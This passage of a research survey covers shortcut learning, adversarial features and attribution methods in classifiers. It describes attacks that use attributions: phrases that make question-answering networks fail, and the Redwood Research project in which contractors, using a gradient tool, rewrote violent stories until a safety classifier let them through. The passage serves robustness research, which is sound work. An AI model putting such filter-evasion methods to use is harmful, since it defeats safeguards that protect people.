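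The researchers already knew about the tag, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. Their aeroplane result is better evidence that SpRAy can find new shortcuts, and it came from the neural network, which had seemed the sounder model. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips beside each photograph with copies of its edge pixels. In aeroplane photographs, these strips were usually plain blue. SpRAy found a group of heat maps that highlighted the strips, a pattern the researchers had missed when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

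They then filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs without an aeroplane, plain strips raised the aeroplane score, especially at the top and bottom. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this shortcut was weaker than the horse tag.

SpRAy makes the work manageable, but a person still has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) apply OSCAR, the ranking method tested on chest X-rays, to each image separately and then group the results to try to make the groups more specific. This can reveal a shortcut that affects only some images and would be hidden by averaging over the whole dataset. Like OSCAR, however, the method needs a suspected cue to start from, so it could not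 have found the photographer's tag on its own.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now train a small classifier on top of a foundation model, which has learned a general way of representing images without labels for any particular task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such foundation models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

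Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model that learned by matching medical images with their captions. The researchers trained a classifier on top of it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using images from the NIH and from a mixed public collection on GitHub. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It raised false alarms on 14% of the negative test images overall, but on 40% of those from GitHub (10 of the 25). With so few images, the true rate for GitHub is quite uncertain.

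To look for a cause, the researchers adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to explain why PubMedCLIP treated two images as similar. In the pairs they show, the similarity between positive X-rays came largely from text printed on both. They could do this analysis without knowing where the images came from or having a particular diagnosis to test. To measure the harm, however, they relied on the breakdown by source.

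CLIP, a general image model trained with captions, had a weakness much like the horse classifier's. It treated photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text returned accuracy with the logo to 85.0%. Two models trained without captions were almost unaffected by the logo, but they relied on the people in photographs of fish. In a test where people no longer helped to identify the fish, one model's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and the other's from 83.1% to 75.6%.

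The industrial example was a simple detector that compares photographs of products with photographs of flawless ones. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some attribution scattered over the background. The researchers recalculated the attributions by fineness of detail instead of by position, and found that the scattered part came from very fine patterns across the whole picture, which a routine change could remove. When they switched to better software for shrinking the photographs, the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality improved. Blurring the pictures slightly before analysis almost eliminated the loss in overall performance. These figures cover only five of the 15 product types, chosen because the detector had done well on them.

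BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every specialised model built on it. The researchers describe their findings as the first of their kind for models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported shortcuts in every detector it examined.

### Removing a shortcut once it is found

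The simplest fix is to change the training data, for example by cropping out the tags. This doesn't always work. The skin-cancer classifier trained without coloured patches still reacted to them. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting a model that has already learned a shortcut. Most of them divide the data into groups by class and cue, such as horse pictures with a tag, horse pictures without one, and other pictures with and without one.

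| Method | How it corrects the model | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group | Group labels for a balanced set |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors | Group labels for all training and validation images |
| P-ClArC | Removes the pattern of internal activity that represents the cue | Cue labels for a representative sample |
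| RR-ClArC | Retrains the model with a penalty for reacting to that pattern | Cue labels for a representative sample |
| CFKD | Adds generated images in which the cue has changed but the correct answer hasn't | A teacher who can judge the generated images |

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions hard. In most of their datasets, they used 800 images for training and 200 for validation (choosing a method's settings). The cue matched the class so closely that the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images each. With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is very difficult to tell which settings work best.

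CFKD improved the models most consistently, and the methods based on explanations generally did better than Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO, which don't use them. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the assessment is not fully independent. CFKD needs no group labels, but it does need a teacher, in practice a human expert, to judge which changes matter to the task. In experiments, a model without the shortcut can replace the expert, but a developer who already had such a model would have little reason to repair the faulty one.

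The other methods depend on labels that developers rarely have, so Delzer and Bender also tested them with labels produced by SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was complex or the rare groups were very small. In one dataset of faces, for instance, gender was a misleading cue for blond hair. A model can recognise gender from a beard, the shape of the chin or make-up, so the heat maps don't fall into distinct groups as they did for the horse tag.

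*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find shortcuts in a trained model using images labelled only with the correct class, so nobody has to label the cue. For each class, a program breaks the model's internal activity into about ten recurring patterns, which might represent feathers or water. The researchers then take the images the model got wrong and use the gradient to find which patterns would have to change to correct each error.

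They reason that a horse the model misses probably lacks the shortcut, because it does have the features of a horse. The correction should therefore switch the shortcut on. For a car mistaken for a horse, it should switch the shortcut off. The score for a pattern is the average of these two tendencies:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false alarm}}).$$

$E_{\text{missed}}$ is the share of missed images in which the correction switches the pattern on, minus the share in which the correction switches it off. $E_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the share of false alarms in which the correction switches the pattern off, minus the share in which the correction switches it on. If the two values were 0.7 and 0.6, the score would be 0.65, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55 for a likely shortcut.

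Suppressing the suspicious patterns, without retraining, raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading cue for the type of bird. The gain was up to 10.4 points on the CelebA face photographs, where gender was a misleading cue for blond hair. The suspicious patterns in Waterbirds matched the background fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other patterns. In CelebA, the corresponding figures were only 0.16 and 0.12. Suppressing a pattern can therefore help even when nobody knows exactly what it represents, but the developer then learns less about what is wrong with the model.

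The method also relies on examining the classifier's mistakes. If every horse photograph had carried the tag and no other photograph had, a classifier that used only the tag would have made no errors on images from the same source.

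## An experiment that trained models on adversarial perturbations

People can see the photographer's tag and tell that it has nothing to do with horses, but image classifiers also use patterns too faint for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns are one reason adversarial examples work. They proposed that adversarial examples can exploit something the classifier has correctly learned about its data. Many researchers had treated them as a malfunction, caused for instance by too little training data.

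### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" in a broader sense than one part of the input. For them, it is any number that a program could calculate from an image, such as how furry an animal looks. Write $y$ for the correct answer, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $f(x)$ for the feature's value in image $x$, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the correct answer:

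$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y \cdot f(x)\bigr] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data. A useful feature is also robust if it still predicts the answer after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

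Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). Ear shape might average 0.8 in the first formula, and an attacker could lower that by only 0.1, to 0.7. A faint texture spread over the whole picture might average 0.5, but an attacker could lower that by 2, because thousands of tiny pixel changes add up, as they did in the mole picture. The texture's average would then be −1.5, so it would indicate the wrong animal.

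Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two features, since both improve accuracy. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y)\Bigr],$$

which discourages the classifier from using the texture.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. It had five steps:

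1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Pick a new class for each training photograph and alter the photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class. The researchers did this with projected gradient descent, the search that Organisation D used on its content filter.
3. Label the altered photograph with the new class.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered photographs and their new labels.
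5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The permitted change was equivalent to shifting every colour value by about two of the 255 brightness steps, so the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. In one version, the researchers picked the new class at random, which left about one label in ten correct by chance. In the other, they moved every class to the next one in the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every label looked wrong to a person. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of animals in nine groups. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

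| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule provides the stronger evidence, because a classifier that learned from visible shapes would have called dogs frogs and got almost every test photograph wrong. Instead, the new CIFAR-10 classifier was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and gave the rule's label only 16.2% of the time. It could have learned to recognise real frogs only from the faint pattern added to the dogs in its training data, so that pattern must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

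As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained classifier, which should rely much less on faint patterns. A new classifier trained on these altered images was right only 5.8% of the time, and its answers matched the wrong labels 65.5% of the time.

### Training on robust features alone

A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training photograph $x$, the researchers started from a different, randomly chosen photograph and altered it until an adversarially trained classifier represented the two in nearly the same way:

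$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2.$$

Here $g$ stands for the values in the classifier's last internal layer. The resulting image, $x_r$, received the label of $x$. It should contain the patterns that the robust classifier uses to recognise $x$, while any other patterns come from the random photograph and are unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they also built a dataset from the internal layer of an ordinary classifier.

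| Training | Ordinary photographs | Attacked, limit 0.25 | Attacked, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, ordinary classifier's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. This suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. Changing the data doesn't replace adversarial training, though, because the researchers needed an adversarially trained classifier to make the new data, and that classifier was much more robust than the one trained on it.

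Non-robust features may also explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, because two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the ones that learned most from the relabelled photographs were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. The camera stickers that misled skin-cancer apps may have worked for the same reason, since the attackers had prepared them on their own models.

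### How a brittle feature differs from a shortcut

The faint patterns in CIFAR-10 depended less on their source than the photographer's tag did, which was tied to one online collection. The classifiers trained on relabelled photographs still scored 55% (random labels) and 44% (fixed rule) on a newer test set that other researchers had built in the same style as CIFAR-10. These patterns are unreliable because someone can reverse them with a change nobody would notice.

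Different checks therefore reveal the two problems. An external test can show that a model relies on the tag, but it may miss reliance on the faint patterns, because they can also appear in the new photographs and keep the score high. A search for small adversarial changes can find that the model relies on the faint patterns but may overlook the tag. Some cues could have both weaknesses. For example, the fine grain that one hospital's scanner leaves in an X-ray is tied to that hospital and might also be easy to alter.

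### Objections and later work

One objection is that robust features may have leaked into the relabelled photographs. Ear shape is at first unrelated to a random label. But altering a dog to look more like a cat to the classifier may make its ears very slightly more cat-like, and a new classifier could learn from that. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy, so part of the 63.3% could come from such leakage. After training on the fixed-rule labels, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The objection doesn't undermine the fixed-rule result, because the slight change to the ears can't outweigh their much stronger link with the wrong label.

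Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's search minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f_i, x, y)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the classifier under attack and the $f_i$ are ten others trained on the same data. The first term moves $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten correct. The resulting images fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard search.

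Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. The new classifier recognised only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and followed the wrong labels for 75.9%. With standard adversarial examples, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the classifier still followed the visible shapes more often than the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, but Nakkiran used a different network and a different limit on the changes to the images. The faint patterns were useful in both experiments, but how much a classifier relies on them rather than on visible shapes seems to depend on such choices.

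Nakkiran also trained networks to tell black squares from white ones, a task with no faint pattern to learn. The training set had 10,000 images, about 10% of them mislabelled. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all of them, including the mislabelled ones, changed its answer for almost every test image when pixel values changed by 0.01. A simple linear rule would have withstood changes of up to 0.9. Stopping the training early also gave a robust network, so in this case the vulnerability came from overfitting.

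In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that fixing faults such as overfitting will not be enough to remove adversarial vulnerability, because some of it comes from features that do predict the answer. They say they never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from such features, or that the dataset is the only cause. Nakkiran's results fit this narrower claim, but not the most natural reading of the original title.

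Li, Wang and colleagues later questioned how useful these features are outside ordinary classification. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they built robust and non-robust datasets in the same way and used them for other kinds of training, including diffusion training, in which a network learns to remove added noise from images. They then added a simple classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, this ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 in ordinary classification and 0.14 in diffusion training. For robust features, the ratios were 0.88 and 0.86.

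Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one kind of training than real properties of the objects. This is consistent with the original experiment, which defined a useful feature only as one that predicts the label, but it suggests that the faint patterns have little to do with what a frog is. Li and colleagues also report that the robust dataset gave little robustness under other kinds of training, and only limited robustness in ordinary classification against a stronger set of attacks. The 48.2% in the table may therefore be too high.

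### What a heat map can show about robustness

Non-robust features look like noise to people, so an accurate heat map of a classifier that relies on them may look like noise too. A method that produces tidier maps could be leaving out some of the features the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a classifier can't be both faithful to it and meaningful to people.

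Adversarially trained classifiers seem easier to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues cite an observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of these classifiers look more meaningful to people, and Organisation D noticed something similar in its content filters. To explain this, Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case in which two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier is then linear, and its gradient points in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

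Suppose a classifier uses two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. They separate the classes equally well, because the class centres are two standard deviations apart on both. But to move an input from one centre to the other, an attacker has to change the first measurement by 2 and the second by only 0.2. Dividing each average by its variance gives a gradient of (1, 10), so the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second measurement. The line between the centres has the direction (1, 0.1), 79 degrees away from the gradient.

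Adversarial training has the same effect as replacing the true spread with a larger one:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the permitted change grows. If $\lambda$ is 4, the variances become 1.46 and 0.31. The gradient is then about (0.69, 0.33), and its angle to the line between the centres falls to 20 degrees. A gradient that points nearly along that line shows roughly how typical members of the two classes differ, and people are more likely to recognise that difference.

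The proof covers only data of this kind and small permitted changes. It also compares the worst cases for the two types of training, so it doesn't guarantee better gradients for every dataset. For image networks, it offers only a plausible explanation of the observation.

A sensible heat map doesn't show that a model is robust, because a vulnerable model can have one too. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SGDrop on VLCS, a benchmark made up of four photograph collections. SGDrop is a training method that hides the most influential parts of an image so that the model learns to use others. The SGDrop model's heat map for an ordinary photograph of a dog was centred on the dog, but after an attack the map highlighted irrelevant areas. On one of the four collections, the model classified 87.3% of ordinary photographs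 correctly but only 13.1% of attacked ones.

The colours of a heat map can also hide the size of the gradients. Programs often scale the colours to the largest attribution, so the map would look the same if every gradient were ten times larger, although the model could be far more vulnerable.

### More robust networks that relied more on the background

Adversarial training can make a different weakness worse. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested whether networks relied more on objects or on their backgrounds. They collected about 26,000 photographs in ten classes and had people outline the object in each one. They then added random noise either to the object or to the background and measured accuracy at seven noise levels. Their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

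$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)},$$

where $a_{\text{bg}}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two. The denominator allows a fair comparison between networks that cope well with noise and those that don't. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, its RFS is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background does more harm.

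ResNets, a common type of image network, had a much lower RFS after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and the lowest of any group tested. The strength of the attacks used in training had little effect. The adversarially trained ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. All the networks scored at least 90% on unaltered photographs, so accuracy on those photographs would not have revealed the difference.

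Moayeri and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater adversarial vulnerability. One possible explanation draws on the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, under which water behind a ship is a robust feature because no tiny change can hide it. Adversarial training steers a network away from faint patterns, so the network may compensate by relying more on large, stable cues, whether or not they belong to the object.

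Moayeri and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal activity with gradients to make a coarse heat map, and measured how much the highlighted area overlapped with the object. The average overlap was similar across networks, so it did not reveal the large differences found in the noise test. The maps did help to identify individual cues. In the photographs whose maps overlapped least with the object, the researchers found networks using water to recognise ships and twigs to recognise birds.

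### Using attributions during training

Some researchers try to correct both weaknesses at once by including attributions in the training itself. Chen and colleagues developed a method called EGAT, which adds three terms to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EGAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

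The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the network if an attack changes its answer or its Grad-CAM map. The third compares the map with a guide to where the network should look, and the fourth encourages consistent behaviour on blends of two training images. To avoid drawing guides by hand, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of each photograph. This guide is crude because it would give a white wall more weight than a black dog.

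They compared EGAT with seven other methods on eight collections of photographs, using four kinds of attack. Under projected gradient descent, EGAT had the highest accuracy on all eight collections. On LabelMe, for instance, it scored 55.7%, while the next best method scored 7.3%. But none of the seven other methods was plain adversarial training with projected gradient descent, which would have been the most informative comparison.

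Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Without the guide, accuracy under attack was the same or higher on six of the eight collections, and the average rose from 56.5% to 58.1%. Without the adversarial term, accuracy under attack fell to 11.3% on LabelMe. The robustness therefore came mainly from the adversarial term, while the guide mostly affected the quality of the explanations. The adversarial term includes a penalty for changes in the heat map, and the experiment doesn't show whether that penalty contributed to the robustness.

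*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME instead. The method labels a feature as spurious if it has a high attribution that a reference network doesn't support, if the score is very sensitive to it, or if its attribution varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image. It then masks these features, penalises large gradients on them and trains on adversarial examples, repeating these steps until the results stabilise. The reference network is a well-trained ResNet-50. If it had only ordinary training, it probably relies on non-robust features too, so comparing attributions with it is a doubtful way to identify spurious features.

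Wang and colleagues tested a smaller network, ResNet-18, against two attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.01 per pixel, their method raised accuracy from 54.3% to 72.6% under an attack that takes a single gradient step, and from 44.1% to 71.4% under projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 23.1% to 42.0%. But they compared their method only with a baseline they describe as non-robust. The method includes adversarial training, which alone could account for the improvement.

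## Text models attacked through their most influential words

Developers can also use attributions to plan attacks on their own models. Organisation E, for example, ranked the words of a post by their gradients and altered the most influential ones first. Text suits this approach because anyone who reads the altered version can judge whether the model's answer should change.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to three neural networks that answered questions about images, tables and paragraphs. Sundararajan and colleagues had already used this method to find that a network that sorted questions by type oddly treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Mudrakarta and colleagues used such clues to write questions that their three networks would get wrong.

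### Questions about images

The image network answered 61.1% of held-out questions correctly. The baseline for its attributions was the same image with an empty question, so the scores measured only the influence of the question's words.

When shown a photograph of a building and asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. The network gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

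Across the dataset, most of the highly attributed words were generic ones such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often received little attribution. In one test based on this finding, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood", so that the answer should have changed. The network still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.

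In the other, they added an opening phrase built from the generic words that influenced the network. The phrase should have made no difference, but putting "in not a lot of words" in front of every question lowered accuracy to 35.5%. As a control, they tried phrases made of words with low attributions, and "tell me" lowered accuracy only to 51.3%.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also report that the network kept more than half its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from the questions. Much of that accuracy didn't depend on the questions, since the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all. Many answers are easy to guess from the picture.

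### Questions about tables and paragraphs

The second network turned each question into a short program that selected rows and columns of a table. Asked "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it chose an operation called "first", which takes the top row. The answer was right only because the table happened to list the countries in order of gold medals. These are the attributions for that choice:

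| which | nation | earned | the | most | gold | medals | column-match symbol | column-match scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.28 | −0.09 | −0.62 | 0.98 | −0.23 | −0.10 | 1.96 |

The last two columns are extra inputs that record whether words in the question match a column heading. The attributions add up to 0.99, so the question and the matches together raised the probability of "first" from almost zero to almost one. The word "most" counted against "first", as it should, but "gold" and the column match outweighed it. The network's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the test with rearranged tables.

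Mudrakarta and colleagues then added phrases to the questions, as they had done for images. The table below shows the combined effect of each set of phrases, where an answer counts as correct only if it remains correct for every phrase in that set.

| Network | Original accuracy | With control phrases | With phrases chosen from attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61.1% | 46.9% | 19.0% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 27.1% | 3.3% |

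The comparison for tables is somewhat unfair, because the researchers combined four attack phrases but only two control phrases. Even with single phrases, though, accuracy was 10.0% when the question ended with "in not a lot of words" and 30.7% when it ended with "please answer". The attack phrases were also longer than most of the controls, which may have contributed to the difference.

For the third network, which found answers in paragraphs, the researchers don't report accuracy before and after the attacks. They analysed 1,000 attempts to mislead it with a method published by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which adds a sentence to the paragraph. The sentence looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. When it left out a noun or adjective with a high attribution, 37% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest. For example, when the network was asked who was Count of Melfi,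 an added sentence about the mayor of Bracco didn't fool it, but one about the mayor of Melfi did. Attributions therefore helped to predict which attacks would work, although the researchers show only a few examples of attacks they improved.

All three networks are far weaker than current language models, which have their own shortcuts. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) describes the same approach applied to systems that answer blind people's questions about images, where a wrong answer could cause an accident.

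### Searching for missed injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether adversarial training could make a model extremely reliable. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. The team paid people to search for the classifier's mistakes with a tool that included attributions.

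Testing on random examples revealed little about the remaining failures. Of the 2,447 injuries in 100,033 examples, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two after it. The original classifier's threshold was so cautious that it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

To find more failures, contractors rewrote violent passages until the classifier accepted them as safe. The tool helped them in two ways:

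- It highlighted the most influential words in yellow. It measured influence by the size of the gradient, $\lVert \partial f / \partial e_i \rVert$, where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$.
- When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements in order of how far each would lower the classifier's score.

The team trained the classifier on the failures from this search, failures that people had written without the tool, and paraphrases produced by GPT-3. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one failure.

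| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time by more than a third in both cases, and adversarial training roughly doubled it. But the team measured the tool as a whole and didn't test the highlighting separately. The ranked replacements may account for most of the benefit, since they show directly what a change would do.

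*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested highlighting influential words without suggesting replacements. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its label, genuine or fake, without changing what the reviews said about the stay. Some saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients while they practised, and everyone then edited new reviews without highlights.

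When the classifier was BERT, a neural language model, participants who had practised with highlights did no better than those who hadn't. Word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. These weights show which words matter across all reviews, while highlights show only which words matter in the review on the screen.

Ziegler's contractors could see the highlights throughout, which may have made the highlights more useful. In another part of the hotel study, participants attacked a linear classifier. During practice, participants who could see its word weights changed its answer for 36.7% of the reviews, compared with 8.2% for those who couldn't. On the new reviews, where nobody could see the weights, the first group changed its answer for 16.0% and the second for 15.0%.

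### How the team later judged the project

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. Adversarial training hadn't lowered the failure rate on random stories. A team member using the tool needed only about 40 minutes to find a flagrant failure, in which the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10% even though a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly.

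Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. Many contractors reused the same simple tricks, and most of their examples were borderline, such as a sentence that only hinted at an earlier injury. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting these attacks. Ziegler still thought the tool was strong, but regretted that the team's first announcement had been too positive about the overall results.

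### Whether this was the only success

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, a critic of research on feature attribution, said the injury project was the only case he knew of where attributions had taught people something new about a model. But it had taken a lot of human effort, he said, and had explored only small changes to existing texts. In his view, attributions describe how a model treats individual inputs, so they reveal little about how it treats very different ones. He thought developers could learn the same things by looking at how a model handles its test examples.

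Casper was right about the effort, but the injury project wasn't the only example. Four years earlier, Mudrakarta and colleagues had used attributions to find a few phrases that made two networks fail across entire test sets, without a new search for each question. Ordinary test questions would probably not have revealed this weakness, because few people begin a question with "in not a lot of words". The study is better evidence for attribution than the injury project because it compared phrases chosen from attributions with control phrases.

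Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) provide a second counterexample in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They used attributions to find previously unknown shortcuts in a hate-speech dataset, including a link between exclamation marks and the "toxic" label. They also took film reviews that contained a rating, such as 8/10, and changed the rating to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones. BERT's answer changed for 38% of the reviews. Integrated gradients had placed a number among the five most influential words in 78% of them.

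Some models assume that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. Word attributions can't show this known shortcut clearly, because they may highlight every shared word without showing that the cue is the overlap itself. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the shortcut by also retrieving the training examples that had most influenced an answer and highlighting the important words in those.

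### Finding shortcuts with a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, replaced most of the human effort with language models and used no attributions. Their method looks for shortcuts in text classifiers in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and suggests patterns that might act as misleading cues. It writes each pattern as a line of code that gives true or false for any text.
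2. A program removes duplicates, and language models check the code and repair it where necessary.
3. Statistical tests look for patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. The program then selects the ten best.
4. The program takes real texts in which a pattern points to the wrong label and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often.
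5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. Code confirms that the pattern has gone, another language model checks the answer, and the program compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions.

In the third step, Ravuru and Srivastava required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the mole collection where ink appeared on 90% of the malignant half and 10% of the benign half, the odds of cancer are 9 to 1 with ink and 1 to 9 without it, so the odds ratio is 81.

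The fifth step is a paired test. For $n$ texts, it calculates the average change in the classifier's probability for the suspicious label $y$:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j)\Bigr].$$

A pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

The main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the second step. Of the final ten, the paired test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more training. The table shows five of them.

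| Pattern | Label it suggests | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
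| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Word overlap, the cue that highlighting shows poorly, had the largest effect. The odds ratio poorly predicted which patterns the models used, since RoBERTa ignored some that were more strongly linked to the label than those it relied on.

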